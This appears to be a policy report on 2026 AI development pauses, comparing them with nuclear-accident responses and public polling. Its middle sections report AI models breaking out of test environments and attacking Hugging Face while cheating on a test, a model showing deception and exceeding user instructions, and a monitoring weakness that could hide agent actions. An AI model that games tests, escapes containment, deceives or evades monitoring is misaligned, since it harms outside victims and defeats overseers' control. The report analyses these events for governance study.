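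On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get its new models at first. No failure had been reported. Sol was OpenAI's strongest model for cybersecurity, but the company's own tests placed it below the Critical threshold. Only about 20 partners had access until 9 July, when the administration approved a general release, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had evaluated the models, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

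Both companies complied, and ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) describes them as doing so voluntarily. That is fair for OpenAI, which received a request, but Anthropic was obeying a legal order. OpenAI had also just seen the government take a competitor's main product off the market within hours, so it had good reason not to treat the request as optional. As with reactor licensing in 1979, compliance is weak evidence that the companies agreed with the reason for stopping.

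Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI liked the process. Anthropic wanted a law with clear technical standards, and warned that applying the same test to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. OpenAI hoped this kind of government access would not become the default.

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of up to 30 days and explicitly rejecting mandatory licensing. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argued that the administration had then created a licensing regime anyway. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) suggested that officials were using the Anthropic order to punish a company they disliked, while David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said its only aim was to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon".

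### The Astra testing halt

In August OpenAI voluntarily restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model, after tests showed large gains in programming and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's safety framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. A separate training pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. The two pauses overlapped, and both led to tighter security.

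Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company moved its safety research to the new environments first. It estimated that the additional monitoring, which continued after work resumed, used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards were now good enough, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the halt. The halt may have delayed the release by less than 27 days, because OpenAI had never given a release date.

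This pause followed the four steps of a conditional commitment more closely than any other in 2026, and OpenAI stopped at "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for proof. But the company also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were sufficient. Before release, it tested Astra in simulations designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding security systems, and Astra never attempted one. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute noted that the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but still found the behaviour concerning. An outside tester with a say in the release might have prolonged the pause.

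### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

That same day OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, this time more because of the model's behaviour than its abilities. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. A habit of exceeding instructions is more serious when a model works without human help, and OpenAI had expected Astra to be much better at doing so, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

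OpenAI cancelled this release but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while trying to correct the failings that the tests had revealed. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI lost a new product the day before its developer conference and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits the company for the decision but thinks it reckless to leave such decisions to private companies, since trailing competitors have strong incentives to release whatever they have.

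### Moratoria or one company's delays

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Who decided | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A way round the safeguards | All access | US government | 18 days | A new classifier and promises to the government |
| GPT-5.6 | Strong capabilities, no reported failure | General release | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | Government approval |
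| Astra | Hacking tests | Internal work below a new security standard | OpenAI | Up to 27 days before release | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding instructions in tests | Release of that version | OpenAI | Permanent | Nothing; OpenAI cancelled the release |

The Astra halt fits the definition of a moratorium best, because OpenAI suspended a defined activity until it met a stated condition. The Fable order was a temporary prohibition with no published condition for ending it, which makes it closer to a product recall. GPT-5.6 had a staggered launch, and GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled.

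A halt that covers only one organisation can still count as a moratorium. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2014 moratorium on transfers of dangerous material applied only to its own laboratories. But the agency, unlike an AI company, had no competitor that could gain from the delay. Each of the four AI cases required only one company to act, so they are poor evidence about whether the industry would keep to a shared pause.

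OpenAI's decision to halt work by itself weakens the case against acting alone, at least for short periods. It came six months after Anthropic gave up its promise, partly because of its rivals. Altman wrote that the whole field would need shared standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News. A delay of a few weeks gives competitors much less of an advantage than the open-ended pause that Anthropic had feared. No company has tried stopping alone for a year, and it is unclear whether any would.

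### Between a forecast and an accident

A test result should change beliefs more when the test is better at separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out serious attacks by itself. If 90% of dangerous models would pass an easy test, but so would half of the harmless ones, a pass raises the probability of danger only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If 90% of dangerous models but only 5% of harmless ones would pass a harder test, a pass raises it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or 95%. That is about as much as one accident did in the earlier reactor example.

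Anthropic's quick biology tests resemble the easy test in this invented example. Astra's working attack on a browser resembles the hard one and leaves a sceptic much less room for doubt. It proves only that the model can attack, so a sceptic can still doubt that it will, or that criminals will get hold of it. Tests of behaviour, like those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, are more like an accident record because they measure how often a model misbehaves. But they do so in simulations, where a model may act differently from how it acts in real use.

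Test results also lack the immediate publicity of an accident, because a developer sees its own results first and chooses what to publish. Competitors cannot examine an unreleased model, so they must trust the developer's account of it. There is no sign that any competitor stopped work because of what OpenAI found in Astra. Test results have so far been more like forecasts than accidents in how well they persuade others.

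Test results have ended pauses much as accidents do, by giving companies something specific to fix. The 2023 letter gave them nothing specific to repair, whereas Amazon's report identified a method that Anthropic could block, and Astra's results led to a list of security changes that engineers could complete. This kept the pauses short, but as with replacing a faulty valve, fixing the known problem can leave others in place. The new classifier targets the method in Amazon's report, and Anthropic expects people to find more ways round Fable's safeguards.

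## Frontier AI: pauses and slowdown calls after the 2026 incidents

Fable 5 and Astra were held back because of test evidence about what AI models might do. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their training because of failures that had already occurred.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and obtained information that helped them score higher. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable research model that it never meant to release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for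 safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

The attack did limited immediate harm, but many people called it a "warning shot", which in AI debates means an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger seem real.

Similar escapes had happened before without any known pause in training. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening there "for a while", and in April Anthropic disclosed that a model in internal use had gained unauthorised access. But the July attack had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which detected it, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July, before anyone there knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. That made it much harder for OpenAI to deal with the escape quietly.

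The law would not have required OpenAI to report the attack. California and New York require large developers to report safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered this attack. As with the reactor malfunctions before Three Mile Island, an AI near miss can lead to a wider pause only if someone outside the company learns of it.

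### OpenAI's two-week training pause

OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August, but press accounts differ on when the pause took place. ABC News reported that the company "would pause" some training, suggesting that the pause had yet to start. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described it as already complete.

OpenAI's own post supports the second reading. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning had ended by 18 August, although the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also reports that, immediately after the attack, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let this work resume piece by piece.

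The post gives no dates for the two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) puts them in late July, and by 30 July Axios had reported Altman saying that the attack forced the company to pause training. So the pause began in July, although many accounts place it in August.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities. But its tests of Astra produced that evidence in early August, after the two-week pause had begun. The attack was therefore enough to start the pause, and the Astra results can explain only the later restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want people to see its new measures as simply a reaction to the breach, which is fair for the measures as a whole but not for the first pause.

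### A second escape and a second pause

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI described its improved security, another of its agents escaped its restricted environment. The agent was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet and found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it had again stopped training its most capable models.

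The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites. But according to Kahn, OpenAI had until then reported no unauthorised activity after 20 July. The new escape therefore explains the timing better, although the growing number of older incidents must have added to the pressure. Transluce, an independent research company, also said it had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

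The second pause was broader than the first and had a clearer condition for ending. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that the company had stopped all inference for its most capable models, so nobody there could run them. OpenAI would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

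OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found, and barred internet access during frontier training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI also resumed internal use of the models.

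The pause lasted between six and eleven days, depending on whether OpenAI stopped on the day of the escape or only when it announced the halt. The public learned of its end 22 days later, on 23 October.

The July repairs let training restart quickly but left a different way out, which is roughly what should be expected when a company pauses only until it has fixed a known fault. The September repairs went further because OpenAI also looked for flaws it did not yet know about. The day before it announced the restart, however, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

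### Anthropic's quieter pause

Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after reporting two incidents of its own in late July. In one of them, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic announced the pause at the start of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

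The pause covered only the reinforcement learning environments that Anthropic considered higher-risk. Most of this training had restarted by the time of the announcement, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended internal ones.

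Two weeks earlier, on 14 August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to stop. If Anthropic paused soon after its incidents, as its account suggests, its own pause was probably still going on at the time or had only just ended. That would not contradict its August statement, since a company can choose a pause that its policy doesn't require. But outsiders could not reliably tell from public statements which companies had stopped.

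There is no record of a third leading developer pausing. Meta had also disclosed an autonomous hack, according to ABC News, but none of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI is known to have stopped any training. Both companies that stopped had had incidents of their own, and OpenAI's attack did not persuade any developer without an incident to pause. This is evidence against the view that an accident would lead the whole industry to pause.

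### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full text. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" needed to pace progress.

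The petition's signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. In 2023, by contrast, the heads of the leading companies did not sign the Future of Life Institute's letter.

One count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, shows how support varied:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff, to the nearest hundred |
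|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares understate support among the people who matter most for a pause, because senior researchers signed at a higher rate than employees overall, many of whom work in sales or other jobs far from training. But many signers might have refused to sign a call for an actual pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

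### From preparing to slow down to calls for slowing down

Much of the coverage treated "pacing", "slowing" and "pausing" as the same thing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a country or in the world. A government could do that by capping the rate of progress without stopping a training run. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes pacing to mean that companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Only a moratorium requires someone to stop a defined activity, and the petition's signers did not ask for one.

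Some later appeals went further. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought the companies should work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted an industry slowdown. OpenAI had announced the same day that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday.

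That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Amodei published an essay on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also backed the calls for slower development.

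Resigning may be one of the few ways AI researchers can pressure their employers. Unlike the signers of the Berg letter, they have no materials to withhold, but companies compete hard to employ them. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left when Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios in August that even more of the company's researchers would leave if there was no pause.

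### Objections to a slowdown

Some critics suspected the petition's signers of wanting rules that protect established companies from new competitors (regulatory capture), or of advertising how powerful their products were. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the petition, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he agreed with the statement and believes everyone he knows who signed it was sincere. He is probably right about them, but sincere people can support rules that happen to help their employers. A better answer is that the petition asks for tools rather than particular rules, though whoever writes the rules later will still have to deal with this objection.

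Others object that a slowdown would give China the lead, since developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) are catching up there. For this reason, the petition's supporters want an international agreement, which some experts compare to nuclear arms control, with each side able to verify that the other has slowed. Such an agreement would answer the objection to a joint slowdown, but the objection would still apply if American companies slowed alone. The agreement would also require ways to verify training runs, and the signers themselves say these methods do not yet exist.

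Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. This fits Collingridge's idea of entrenchment. Far more people now stand to lose money from an AI slowdown than did from idle reactors in 1979, many of them through shares held in their pensions.

Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown also raises antitrust issues, since competitors usually may not agree to hold back their products. This is a good practical reason for companies to involve the government, and perhaps for Anthropic to ask for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as verifiable.

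Other critics thought the petition was too timid. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to wording such as "may need", and argued that engineers who thought a bridge had a serious chance of collapsing would close it immediately. thezvi agreed with much of this but preferred a mild text that many senior people would sign. Judging by the signatures, he was probably right about the tactics, though a mild text commits its signers to little.

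### How much the incidents caused

The training pauses and the wider calls for a slowdown came within weeks of each other, but the reasons people gave at the time suggest that they had different causes and were not both responses to the Hugging Face attack.

| Text | Date | Mentions the July attack? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism | 4 June | Came before it | AI may soon build its own successors |
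| "Pacing the Frontier" petition | 28 July | No | Automated AI research may outrun control |
| Anthropic's endorsement of the petition | 28 July | No | Its research on AI that improves itself |
| Congressman Gottheimer's statement | 4 August | Yes | Models hacked real organisations |
| OpenAI's post on slowing down | 18 August | Yes | The attack and Astra's hacking abilities |

The petition therefore resembles the anticipatory appeals of 1974 and 2023 in its reasoning, despite its timing. The signers' comments also suggest this. thezvi quotes eight, and only one refers to "recent events", while most of the others discuss the speed of progress or what more capable systems might do. He chose the quotations, so they are not a fair sample, but if the attack had been the signers' main reason, more of them would probably have mentioned it.

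The idea of a coordinated pause also predated OpenAI's disclosure of the attack. Forty-seven days earlier, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Well before that, *Coordinated Pausing*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, had proposed a scheme for developers to pause together based on evaluations.

The timing still matters. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and thezvi wrote that it had changed his view of whether OpenAI should stop. The attack may have persuaded people to sign the petition who would otherwise have ignored it, and it certainly won the petition more attention in Washington. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, cites the escapes as proof that AI needs mandatory rules in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He also backs the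 petition there, although it never mentions the escapes. This is close to Kingdon's description of an event drawing attention to a proposal that its supporters already had.

Some people reversed the order and credited the petition with the training pauses. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who called the pauses a possible "success story" for the petition. But Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI's first pause, so if his account is accurate, the petition did not cause that one. The petition may have made both companies more willing to disclose their pauses.

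Some of the security work had begun earlier too. Anthropic announced in September that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, but it had started moving them in April, three months before the attack.

### Three proposals in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action in August, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

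| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

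The MONITOR Act most closely resembles reactor licensing. Compliance would be easy to check because companies can't easily hide a public release. But the act would require approval only at release, and both the July attack and the September escape took place during internal testing. The SAFE AI Act fits these incidents better because evaluators inside a company could see what happens before release, and a developer would be liable if its models attacked somebody else.

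The SAFE AI Act is also the only one that would let the government limit the speed of progress, and a limit of zero could amount to a moratorium. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would have begun around June 2028, almost two years after the attack. Downs's attention cycle suggests that much of the alarm could have faded by then. Congress did not pass a moratorium after Three Mile Island either, but in 1979 a regulator could already stop issuing licences.

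### What companies had changed by December

The clearest changes were to the companies' internal security. OpenAI moved frontier training offline and extended its monitoring to far more of its research. Its staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert about it within 30 minutes. Anthropic built a system that ends a task and alerts a person when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

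Despite the summer's pauses, no company had promised to limit how fast its models improved, and the verifiable joint mechanism that Anthropic said the world needed "as soon as possible" did not exist. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable pacing across the industry instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

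On 24 November the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

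If developers react to alarm by releasing fewer products while they continue to train models, outsiders may mistake the drop in releases for a halt in training.

### Compliance and duration

| Pause | Work that stopped | Evidence that it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The company's own account | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold longer |
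| Anthropic, from about late July | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | The company's own account | Several weeks, with some environments still paused in September |
| OpenAI, September | Training and use of its most capable models | The company's own account | 6 to 11 days |

These cases add to the earlier comparison, in which Uber's was the only voluntary pause after an accident. Compliance looks complete, which is unsurprising when a company orders its own staff to stop. No outside group is known to have checked that the training runs were paused. The evidence of compliance is therefore weaker than for the recombinant DNA pause, when scientists in other laboratories could notice if someone carried on.

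Of five leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), two (40%) are known to have stopped some training. The other three broke no promise, because neither pause applied to them. The pauses held wherever they applied, but their limited coverage left most of the industry free to continue.

The pauses were also very short. Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads for about nine months after the death in Tempe, and the shortest completed moratorium in the earlier table lasted four and a half months. OpenAI could restart quickly because it had identified the faults, could repair them in software and needed nobody's permission. Its competitors also kept training, so every extra week would have put it further behind.

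It is too early to judge how long the new rules will last. In August OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that sets its safety thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. The new monitoring is expensive and the company can drop it at any time, whereas utilities could not repeal the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirements after Three Mile Island.

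## Surveys and forecasts: how long alarm lasts and which AI pause is likelier

By early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Its chances of passing one depend partly on how long people stay alarmed. Pollsters tracked how American opinion changed after three nuclear accidents, and an economist measured a similar effect in insurance records after floods.

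### American opinion after three nuclear accidents

Before the Three Mile Island accident, Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points in polls by the Harris organisation. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, shows how the gap then changed:

| Harris polls | Supporters' lead |
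|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after it | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead twice |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

By August, support had regained 18 of the 25 points it had lost. It fell again when the Kemeny Commission published its report on the accident, so an official inquiry may revive fading alarm. The licensing pause did not follow these swings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its formal policy in early October, after most of the first alarm had passed, and withheld full-power licences until the following August.

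Opinions about safety hardly moved. The share of people who thought nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by two points, to 30%, between October 1978 and the week after the accident. One explanation in *Resources* is that people interpreted the accident according to what they already believed.

Chernobyl had a much longer effect. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's archive of polls, reports that 62% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants after the accident, the first time a majority had done so. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) reports that 60% were still opposed in March 1999. Chernobyl was a far worse accident than Three Mile Island and the second in seven years, so it may have confirmed a suspicion that many people already had.

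This opposition required little sacrifice from people, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors for other reasons. It was also limited to new plants, and by the early 1990s strong majorities supported using nuclear energy as one source of electricity. The AI equivalent would be to oppose more powerful models while continuing to use the current ones.

Pollsters got different results on how Fukushima affected support for nuclear power, largely because they asked different questions. On 15 and 16 March 2011, days after the accident began, a survey of 814 adults found that 58% felt less supportive of expanding nuclear power than a month earlier (Civil Society Institute's *After Fukushima* (2011)). In a Quinnipiac poll, 38% said that the accident had made them less likely to support new plants. Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) found that 57% of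 Americans favoured using nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later.

Gallup asked new samples the same question before and after the event. This measures change better than asking people whether the news changed their minds, because those people may only be reporting that it upset them. Even a repeated question can mislead if the first survey was taken too long before the event. Live Science's *Fukushima Disaster Chilled Opinions on Nuclear Power* reports Yale surveys in which support for new plants was six points lower in May 2011 than in 2010. But Gallup's figure had already fallen five points between 2010 and the days before the accident, so Fukushima may have caused little of the drop Yale found.

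In the same March 2011 survey, 53% said they would support a moratorium on building new reactors if energy efficiency and renewable power could meet the country's needs for the near term. That condition removed the main reason to oppose one. No moratorium followed, and in February 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors in Georgia.

### Insurance purchases after floods

Buying insurance costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than a poll answer. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) uses records of all US flood insurance policies over 18 years and 643 floods serious enough for a president to declare a disaster. The year a flood hits a particular community is close to random, and the federal government sets premiums without regard to whether a home has just flooded. A rise in purchases should therefore mostly reflect a change in how likely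 people think another flood is.

Insurance coverage in flooded communities rose to a peak 9% above its usual level and then declined steadily. After nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. If a second flood hit the same community, the same rise and decline followed.

Most communities have decades of flood records, so people who used the whole record would hardly react to one more flood. Gallagher found that residents' behaviour instead fits a model in which recent floods count for more than older ones. Residents may forget older floods, or those who remember them may move away. Flood insurance coverage returned to normal faster in places with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason.

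Communities that were not flooded but received the same local television news also bought more insurance. Their increase was a third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted six years. It was no larger where the flooded community's flood history was very similar to their own, so viewers seem to have reacted to the coverage without considering how relevant it was to their own risk.

These results fit the idea that concern fades faster than the reasons for it, but they are poor evidence about how long a moratorium will last. A homeowner has to renew a policy every year, while many moratoria stay in force until somebody acts to end them. A homeowner also has no competitor pressing for the insurance to lapse. The results are most comparable to precautions people take voluntarily. Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewing policies could preserve the higher coverage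 after a flood, and a legislature does something similar when it writes permanent rules soon after an accident. He also warns that some homeowners may overreact and buy too much insurance, and legislators could overreact in the same way.

### Polls on pausing AI before and after July 2026

Most Americans wanted slower AI development long before the July attack. In August 2023, 72% of voters preferred slowing it down, according to a YouGov survey cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). Two years later, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reported that 67% of adults favoured a temporary pause on systems able to outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it.

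That is close to the support for a reactor moratorium in 1979. After Three Mile Island, between 67% and 75% of Americans approved of a temporary halt to new plants until the safety questions were resolved. About two-thirds of the public may support this kind of pause whether or not an accident has just happened.

The best comparison of opinion before and after July 2026 comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked the same question both times. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September.

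Polls on the speed of AI development show no jump either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of adults held that view in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a share of 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) put the share at 64% among 2,140 adults interviewed from 24 to 28 September. The February and September figures are almost identical, but 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, and 75% of those with an opinion said "too quickly".

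The attack could have caused a rise in July or August that had passed by late September. People may also have come to feel more strongly without changing their positions. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, though much of that increase could have come before July.

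The choices offered to respondents make a much bigger difference. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of likely voters on 10 and 11 June that offered several pairs of policies. Its results appear below with those of other polls, including a Data for Progress poll, reported by Common Dreams, on a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The plan would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligent systems altogether.

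| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | For or against a temporary pause | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | A ban on more powerful systems or mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders–Casar plan | More than two-thirds |
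| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults nationally | Four options on the pace of development | 30% |

The September poll also let people choose to slow development down, and 47% did. In total, 77% wanted companies either to stop or to slow down, so the drop between the first and last rows doesn't show that support for a pause halved. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

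The June survey also asked about banning a local data centre. 57% preferred a ban to a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred it to one with required safeguards. Describing the alternative differently changed support by 19 points, whereas answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question changed by two points over six months that included the attack. Pollsters found a larger effect in 1979, when different assurances about safety shifted opposition to new reactors by 40 points.

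Before-and-after polls also mix the effect of an incident with the effects of everything else that happened in between. Researchers can avoid this with a survey experiment, in which they tell some randomly chosen respondents about an accident and others about a worrying test result, then ask everyone the same question about a pause. The difference between the groups would show how the trigger affects stated support, but not whether it affects anyone's willingness to campaign or vote for a pause.

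### Why popular support may not produce a pause

People can sincerely support a pause and still care more about other things. In 1979, Americans repeatedly named the energy crisis as the country's most important problem after inflation and the cost of living. That helps explain how Congress could reject a moratorium on new reactors that most Americans said they wanted.

Survey respondents can also support a pause without giving up a product, a job or the value of their pension. A small industry that expects to lose billions will usually lobby harder than a large public with a mild preference. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. That question tests the preference a little harder because it mentions a drawback, but it doesn't specify who would bear it.

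Politicians respond more when an issue could decide an election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. Because the parties are nearly tied, neither has much to fear from voters who want a pause, but a party that took up the issue could gain support from adults who trust neither.

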